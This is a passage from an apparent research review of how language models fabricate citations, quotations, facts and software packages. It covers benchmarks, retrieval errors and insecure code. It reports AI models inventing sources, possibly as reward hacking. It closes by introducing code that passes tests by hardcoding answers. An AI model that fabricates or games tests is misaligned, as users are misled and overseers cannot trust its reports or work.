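(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay above a confidence of two thirds.)

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long subtracted points for wrong answers. Earlier tests of fabrication in language models did too, but their instructions mostly didn't mention the penalty. Kalai and colleagues think it should be explicit because the right amount of caution depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. A model that suits a high penalty will be too cautious under a low one, so no single model can be best under both unless the instructions state a confidence threshold. If they do, the same model can answer more questions at a threshold of 0.5 and fewer at 0.9, and testers can check that its error rate falls as the threshold rises.

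They also want the penalty added to the main tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for software. A few extra tests of fabrication wouldn't change much if every other test still rewarded guessing.

The rule depends on a model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. System A in the previous section was 80% confident on every task, so it would answer everything at a threshold of 0.75 and nothing at 0.9. Neither threshold would separate its failures from its successes. System B, which was 95% confident on the tasks it got right and 20% confident on the others, would decline exactly its 20 failures at either threshold. An overconfident model, such as one that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, would answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of two points per question. The penalty would give its developer a strong reason to fix the overconfidence,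 but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the rule, so they didn't measure whether it reduces fabrication.

### Fake citations as a test of the incentive

If training rewards answers that look well supported, trained models should invent sources when a user asks for them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this in a pre-registered study, with predictions and methods fixed before any model answered a question. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that appears to have sources.

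The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. Twelve open models from three families answered all the questions. The families had 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each included a base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. Naboulsi later added three more models, including a base model with 72 billion parameters.

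Each model received every question with four different instructions. One version simply asked the question and another requested at least two citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| | Plain question | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained, first 12 models | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Post-trained, all 15 models | 35.2% | 74.9% |
| Base, first 12 models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
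| Base, all 15 models | 11.9% | 10.1% |

Asking for citations roughly doubled the fabrication rate in post-trained models. Only the instruction changed, so this is a controlled comparison. The three original base models fabricated less when asked for citations because they often ignored the request and cited nothing. Like the post-trained models, the added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%.

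Longer answers have more room for citations, so a third instruction asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of those answers, about 28 percentage points fewer than when asked for citations, so the request for sources has an effect beyond that of length. Part of that effect arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. Adjusting for the number of citations considerably reduced the difference between base and post-trained models but didn't remove it.

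Fabrication also rose steeply with post-training. On questions about real but rarely cited works, it went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage among the first 12 models, and from 8.1% to 44.8% among all 15. Most of the increase was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which introduce preferences and other rewards, added less. This is some evidence against the idea that rewards are the main cause.

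The results did not support Naboulsi's more specific prediction that the rise would be steepest for real but obscure works, where a model would be most likely to invent something. Among the first 12 models, fabrication didn't rise significantly faster on questions about those works than on questions about well-known ones. That study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, before correcting for the number of tests. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly slower for obscure works than for well-known ones.

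The study doesn't prove that reward causes fake citations, because Naboulsi never varied the reward. A model that has learned to follow instructions would also produce two citations when told to, whether or not it could recall two real ones. But the study does show that a careless reward would make the problem worse. A simple automated judge that looked only at the surface features of citations preferred the final post-trained models to their base models 86% of the time. It was rewarding the number of citations, since its preference fell to 52% when both answers had the same number.

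The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages. Naboulsi relied on a language model with web search to decide whether many of the citations were real. One person checked a sample of 150 citations by hand. In that sample, 78% of the citations that the full checking procedure labeled fabricated were fabricated, and the procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations. The gap between the request for citations and the request for length was 28 points, up from 13 before a correction for real-looking citations that the databases had wrongly approved. The study included no leading commercial model.

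The fourth instruction told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across the first 12 models, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% for the plain question to 31.9% with this instruction. Models that readily invent sources can evidently cite much less often when the instruction changes.

### Signals inside the model

Models sometimes fabricate an answer even after detecting that they shouldn't give one. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find the point at which they settle on answering or abstaining. The researchers compared answerable questions with three other kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

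Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin from a model's scores for the first token of its response. The margin is the highest score for a token that begins an answer minus the highest score for a token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know", so a positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average discrimination of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models had useful information about which questions they couldn't answer, but it often wasn't enough to stop them from answering.

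To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each internal component and trained the gates to make the model answer or abstain when it should. They kept the components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, or closed under pressure to open, which were a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

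Simply strengthening the later components would reduce fabrications but lose almost as many answers to answerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified these components by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that models leaned towards answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they leaned towards abstaining rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

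The researchers also trained a small separate classifier to decide whether the model should answer, using the same signals, the contributions of the identified components. It was correct on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32.0%. The average improvement was smaller, at 6.9 percentage points, on two collections of questions that it hadn't seen in training. HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's internal activity, was correct on about 79% of the original questions, so the circuit isn't the only way to get this information. Other detectors of this kind were less accurate than the model's own margin.

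The mechanism is more complicated than two opposing switches. When the researchers removed the components that promote answering, the models became more inclined to answer and worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Those components evidently carry some of the information about what is answerable. The experiments also don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are a large part of the problem. If a model is asked for a birthday it never learned, the question has an answer, but the model may have no comparable internal signal that it lacks the fact.

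Nguyen and colleagues cite eight earlier studies that trained models to decline to answer, five by fine-tuning and three by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. Their own classifier leaves the model unchanged, so its results don't measure what such training can achieve.

### How often current models decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a measure of how they behave when they lack a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test measures factual recall and reports three figures, which Artificial Analysis defines in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as follows.

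Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partly or not at all. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. The net score follows the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

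The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, though it is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score. At its maximum reasoning effort, its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. It fails to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. It gives a right or wrong answer to about 91% of questions, and about 13% of those answers are wrong.

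Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only about 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 64, the third-highest score. With that hallucination rate, its accuracy can be at most about 65%. At that accuracy, Argon would answer about 67% of questions and get 1.4% of all questions wrong. If its accuracy is lower, it answers fewer questions and gives slightly more wrong answers, but never on more than about 4% of all questions. Argon therefore gives at most about a third as many wrong answers as Fable, but the share of questions it answers is at least 24 percentage points lower.

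Which of them is more useful depends on the cost of a mistake. The table applies the penalties worked out above to the same answers, with two possible values for Argon's accuracy:

| | Net score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 65% accurate | 64 | 61 | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 50% accurate | 48 | 44 | 32 |

Fable comes first only when the penalty for a wrong answer is about equal to the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 9, its score is below zero, so a user would do better with no answers at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, because a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold.

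A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Someone who chooses a model by this figure alone could get one that can answer few of their questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking. A test that penalises wrong answers therefore counts towards a score that developers like to advertise, which is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues recommended.

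### Wider knowledge or more declining

Scores were far lower when the test began in November 2025. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with a net score of 13, and that only four of 40 models scored above zero at that point.

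For some time after that, the leading models improved more at declining than at recalling facts. On the original questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 56% and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. A version of the page that included newer models gave the highest accuracy as 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gave as 28% in one place and 26% in another. Artificial Analysis' figures later put the lowest rate at 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20.

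Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on it for that reason, so a rise in scores from the earlier version to this one probably understates the improvement. Across 86 models, the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers raised their models' scores by training on the public questions.

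Comparing an older and a newer model from the same company gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from. Claude 4.1 Opus's accuracy, about 36%, can be calculated from its published hallucination rate of 48% and net score of 4.8. The earlier Gemini figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article that gives a slightly lower accuracy than the leaderboard does.

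| | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (original questions) | 36% | 31% | 67% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 12% | 91% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (original questions) | 54% | 40% | 94% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (version 1.1) | at most 65% | 1.4% to 4% | at most 67% | 4% |

For Anthropic's models, wider knowledge explains all of the fall in wrong answers. Fable is slightly more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to guess when it doesn't have the right answer, but it has the right answer much more often. For Google's models, declining to answer explains most of the fall. If Argon were 65% accurate and still guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro, it would get about 30% of questions wrong. Better knowledge would then account for the fall from 40% to 30%, and declining for the rest. If Argon's accuracy is below 65%, declining accounts for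 even more.

The two companies have reduced wrong answers in different ways, with opposite effects on coverage. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training models to decline, because the models also differ in size, data and much else, and the questions changed.

Extra reasoning seems to do little to reduce fabrication. Fable's accuracy on version 1.1 was 77% at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at maximum, with net scores of 64, 65 and 67. So it got 12% to 13% of questions wrong at every level, with a hallucination rate of 57% to 59%. The comparison is controlled but doesn't include low effort. Thinking for longer can correct a miscount or a slip in logic, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it didn't make Fable noticeably more willing to decline.

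## Giving models sources to draw on

Retrieval can draw on the web, a database of court cases or a company's own files. It takes several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer.

### From a question to a cited answer

Journalists asked AI assistants "Should I be worried about the bird flu?" for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The answers illustrate what can go wrong at each step, although an outsider can't always tell which step caused a particular error.

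The model first turns the question into a search query. The user didn't mention a country or a date, so a query such as "bird flu risk" might return pages about poultry farms on another continent. A poor query may also return nothing relevant, and the model may then wrongly report that nothing exists. Perplexity, an assistant known for its web search, answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. When Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

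A search engine finds and ranks documents that match the query, but some may be outdated or unsuitable. Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu with the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Google's Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as factual and cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

Whole documents are often too long to give to the model, so software selects passages from them. A common method uses an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can pick those whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method finds passages on the right subject but doesn't check whether they are still true. A 2006 report of a vaccine trial may match the question as well as one from last week. The software may also leave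 out a nearby sentence that gives the date or an important exception.

Next, the model writes an answer from the selected passages and its own memory. It may misread a passage. For example, Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, including "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. The model may also add claims that no source supports. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that don't appear in the cited articles and altered a third.

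Finally, the system attaches citations, but a cited page may be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, but many of them appeared in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

Better search can't prevent the errors a model makes while writing its answer. One test in Google's FACTS benchmark gives the model the document it needs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each scored just under 70% on this test, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

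### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if its sources support everything in it, and true if everything in it is correct. It can be one without the other:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | An assistant names Leo XIV as pope and links to a report of his election | Copilot reports a vaccine trial in Oxford and links to an article from 2006 |
| The source doesn't support it | An assistant names Leo XIV as pope but links to a page about a broadcaster | ChatGPT names Francis as pope five weeks after his death and links to a page about a broadcaster |

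The false answers are real ones from the BBC/EBU study, and the true ones are made up for comparison.

A checker that compares each claim with its cited source would pass Copilot's outdated answer and reject the correct answer with the wrong link, while a checker that looks only for false statements would do the opposite. The two kinds of test can therefore give very different results, even for similar models.

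### The same model with and without search

OpenAI measured how often its GPT-5 models made false claims in long factual answers. On three tests, gpt-5-thinking had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without web browsing, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. The relative reductions were 36%, 43% and 73%, but the absolute reductions were only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points because the model rarely made mistakes even without browsing.

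Real requests seem harder. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations with browsing enabled, OpenAI found that 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

Search makes a bigger difference in absolute terms when the questions are difficult. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had three questions, and a second language model wrote the two follow-ups. The researchers told the models to cite sources for their factual claims.

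An automated judge then took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source, and read its full text where possible. A claim failed if the source didn't exist, if the model had described it wrongly, or if it didn't support the claim. The judge treated programming differently, failing a whole answer if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of programming answers, that failed:

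| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search | Relative change | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | +6% | 44.8% | 33.0% | −26% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | −30% | 84.0% | 29.6% | −65% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | −34% | 85.6% | 29.2% | −66% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | −51% | 25.7% | 29.0% | +13% |
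| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | −29% | 60.0% | 30.2% | −50% |

On average, search lowered the failure rate by 15.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking and 29.8 points for Opus 4.5. The rate rose for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus 4.5 in programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Except in programming, the test measures whether the cited sources support the claims, so a failure rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Many may have been true but badly cited.

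The comparison is nearly controlled, but the conversations with and without search weren't identical, because the follow-up questions depended on the model's earlier answers. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' consensus 97% of the time about whether a reference was genuine, but only 88% about whether the source supported the claim. The large differences are probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

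For questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues also counted bad references separately. Subtracting these from all failures gives the share of claims that cited a genuine source that didn't support them:

| | Bad reference | Genuine reference, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
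| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. But GPT-5.2 still cited real papers that didn't support its claims almost as often as it did without search. These errors are harder to notice than invented titles, because the reader has to find the paper and read the relevant part. They accounted for 63% of GPT-5.2's failures without search and 88% with it.

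Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model may have cited a paper after seeing only a summary or a few lines of it. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which probably explains much of the difference between them. Part of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

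Mistakes can also persist through a conversation, because the model receives its earlier answers along with each new question. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were early customers for retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised its assistant as providing "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested leading commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and found fabrication rates of 17% to 33%. They judged that retrieval appeared to improve answers to legal questions but that serious problems remained. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Naboulsi considers the fabrication rates especially troubling because the tools search a database of cases before they answer; however, the search may not find the right case.

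Those products have since changed, but the questions are still difficult. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the same study, and about a third of the claims that GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 made with web search failed. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they count individual claims and the models searched the open web instead of a legal database.

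Newer tests require finished legal work. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, wrote a benchmark in which an agent gets a client's files and has to produce a document, such as a report on the contracts of a company the client wants to buy. Harvey describes the files as a closed set that the agent must search. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can find and use facts in the documents it has, rather than whether it can find the right precedent among millions of cases.

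Artificial Analysis runs its own version, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion on an expert's list. When the test began in July 2026, the best model passed 14.2% of tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026).

That version didn't check separately for fabrication. The current one, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material fabrication, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Three language models act as judges. These are some of the results at maximum reasoning effort:

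| | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Material fabrications per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

A rate of 0.03 amounts to three or four material fabrications in all 120 tasks, so the best systems now rarely invent anything important when they have documents to work from. They still fail about four tasks in five, mostly because the work misses something on the expert's list. A system can meet 94.4% of criteria and still fail most tasks. If a task had 27 criteria and a system met each of them independently at that rate, it would meet all 27 only about 21% of the time.

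Meta's model met the most criteria of the 15 leading entries, but it produced more than 50 times as many material fabrications as Astra for Law. A test that checked only for the required points would have ranked it first. Astra for Law did better than OpenAI's general model, but retrieval may not be the only reason, because a version made for legal work may differ in other ways too. The results don't measure Harvey's commercial product, because Artificial Analysis runs the models in its own software.

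### Assistants' answers about the news

The BBC/EBU study is a much broader test of retrieval in everyday use. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, working in 14 languages. They began each question with a request to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, and evaluated 2,709 responses.

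The journalists rated each response on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing, or whether the sources supported the claims
- whether the response separated opinion from fact
- editorialising, in which the assistant adds a point of view that isn't in the source
- context, or whether a non-expert would get a complete picture that doesn't mislead.

They found a significant problem in 45% of responses and at least a minor one in 81%. Significant sourcing problems affected 31%, accuracy problems 20%, missing context 14%, and confusion of opinion with fact 6%. Of the 1,053 responses with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

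| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing but about as accurate as the other assistants, which had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses. Good citations are evidently a poor guide to which assistant is more often right. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its responses and made incorrect or uncheckable claims about its sources in 54%. For example, it credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC for a statement while linking to the American broadcaster NPR. BBC/EBU suggest that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted such claims. This is plausible because Naboulsi found that just asking for citations makes models without search invent more of them.

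The sources an assistant cites also depend on which ones it can use. Of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited in its answers to Radio-Canada, 58% were Wikipedia pages. CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which may explain why ChatGPT used so little of the broadcaster's reporting.

The study has no comparison without search, so it doesn't measure how much retrieval helped. Broadcasters also have an interest in the results, because assistants may draw readers away from their websites. "Significant problem" covers much more than fabrication, including correct answers that leave out an important viewpoint.

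The BBC had done a similar study in December 2024, so its own results can be compared across the two. The share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first study and free versions in the second.

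The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants have changed a great deal since that research, so the percentages may be out of date.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found some of the same kinds of error in a separate test, in which its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time.

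### Which questions retrieval helps with

Retrieval helps most with short questions whose answers are easy to find in a reliable document. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. That is close to the maximum, since about 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty. Without search, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right.

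Models that remember less probably gain more. In the FACTS results that Hacks/Hackers report, scores differ widely when models answer from memory and much less when they can search:

| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of search. Still, the spread between the models shrinks from 46 points to 11.

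Retrieval is less dependable when sources disagree, facts change quickly or the answer requires judgement. Excluding sourcing problems, BBC/EBU found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of those about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The earthquake question has a short factual answer, but articles published on different days gave different totals, and the assistants had trouble telling which was current. Questions that depend on details deep inside a long document are also difficult, as the results on research papers show.

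Access to search may also make assistants less willing to decline to answer. In the BBC/EBU study, assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The study also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted web search. NewsGuard saw this as one reason the chatbots repeated more false information about the news. Other changes to the chatbots may have contributed, but a search nearly always returns something, so a model that might have declined for lack of information can write a confident answer from a poor source.

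## Flawed code, and what tests, scanners and proofs catch

Code is easier to check than most of what a language model writes, because a computer can run it. Some flaws produce an error message within seconds. Others, such as a flaw that lets strangers read a customer list, can go unnoticed for years because the program still does everything its user asked for.

### Five kinds of flaw

Flawed code may fail to run, for example because of a syntax error, or it may run but do the wrong thing, such as charging a customer twice. Functional tests, which check whether a program does its job, catch both kinds of failure, so studies usually report them together. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six leading models 450 tasks, from filling in a single function to rebuilding a large part of a project. Five models produced working code on about 90% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro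 did so on 73.6%.

Such failures have become much rarer on short functions. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 small tasks to 32 models, 100 times each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) failed the functional tests on 31% of attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) failed them on 6%.

A program can also work but be insecure. Such a weakness is an unintended mistake, though it usually causes harm only when an attacker exploits it. In *BaxBench* (2025), an early test with 392 tasks for building the server side of web applications, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

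Newer tests give very different rates of insecure code depending on their tasks. Wu and colleagues built each task from a real vulnerability, left security out of the instructions, and then attacked the finished program with hidden tests. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Every task contained a known trap and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so this result doesn't mean that three quarters of ordinary AI-written code is insecure or broken. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review with its own experiments, reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, another benchmark based on real projects. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests of short functions, the newest flagship models wrote working but insecure code on 13% to 28% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol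 had the lowest rate in those tests, at 13%, but its rate on Wu and colleagues' tasks was 64%.

Security has improved, though unevenly. OpenAI's rate of insecure code on the short functions fell by about 18 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of that improvement had come by GPT-5. Google's rate barely changed, from 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the newer model's code worked far more often, so the insecure share of working code fell from about 44% to 30%.

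An upgrade can also bring back a weakness. When a task involved searching a text, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search. The newest ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text, so an attacker can enter a pattern that takes the computer an extremely long time to match.

Models also call for software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers install from public registries. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected almost 200,000 answers from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models named were invented. An earlier study with the same questions had found 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The commercial rate has fallen only a little, while DeepSeek V3.2,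 the one open model in the new study, invented 4.8%. Small open models can still be much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 39% of the packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters didn't exist.

The ranking of models depends on how Churilov counts. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it named, but it had the smallest share of responses with an invented package, 2.2%. That figure is based on all responses, including the 31.5% in which the model declined or returned no usable code. Among responses that contained code, about 3.1% had an invented package, a higher share than for Claude Haiku 4.5.

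Code can also work and still be unfit to join a project, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or changes unrelated files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate for current models may be lower.

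### Checking that a package exists

Invented packages are the easiest of these flaws to catch, because software can look up the name in the registry. In most cases the installation would fail anyway, but an attacker could register the invented name and put malicious code there. Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and that someone registered one invented name with malware after the tests. At least 23 names suggested by the models had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

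A lookup can't tell a legitimate package from a malicious one, so Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, added a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry record. A simple lookup can also reject correct code. For example, Python programmers write "import cv2" to use a package that the registry lists as "opencv-python". Churilov's earlier versions had made this mistake and relied on outdated registry lists, and correcting both lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

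### Writing, testing and repairing

A coding agent can write code, run the tests, read the error messages and revise the code, repeating this until every test passes or it reaches a limit. The error messages give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the code, often including the line where the program failed. But this process can only fix faults that the tests expose.

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the highest temperature in a list, in degrees Celsius, and an agent writes this:

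```python
def highest(temps):
    best = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

The function goes through the list and keeps the largest number found so far. The tests check that it returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4; 7 for a list containing only 7; and 12 for the list 12, 12. All three pass, so the loop ends. But for a week with temperatures of −5, −2 and −8, the function returns 0, because its starting value is 0 and none of the temperatures is greater.

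If a tester adds that week to the tests, the new test fails because the function returns 0 instead of −2. The agent can then change the function to start from the first temperature in the list instead of from zero, and all four tests pass. But the repaired function crashes on an empty list, for which the original returned 0, and no test covers that case.

Wu and colleagues describe a realistic version of the same problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had to rebuild part of a Java program that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote the code and its own tests, fixed a problem with corrupt files that the tests revealed, and expanded the tests from 27 checks to 33. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because Kimi had used a standard file reader in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude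 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe mode and passed all the hidden tests.

More work doesn't reliably make code more secure if none of it concerns security. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many steps per task as Fable 5 and produced secure code less often. Some failures came from memorization rather than haste, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproducing the original project's code, including its vulnerability.

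### Passing the tests without doing the task

A program could also pass the three temperature tests by looking up each test's list in a table and returning the stored answer, but it would be useless for any other list.

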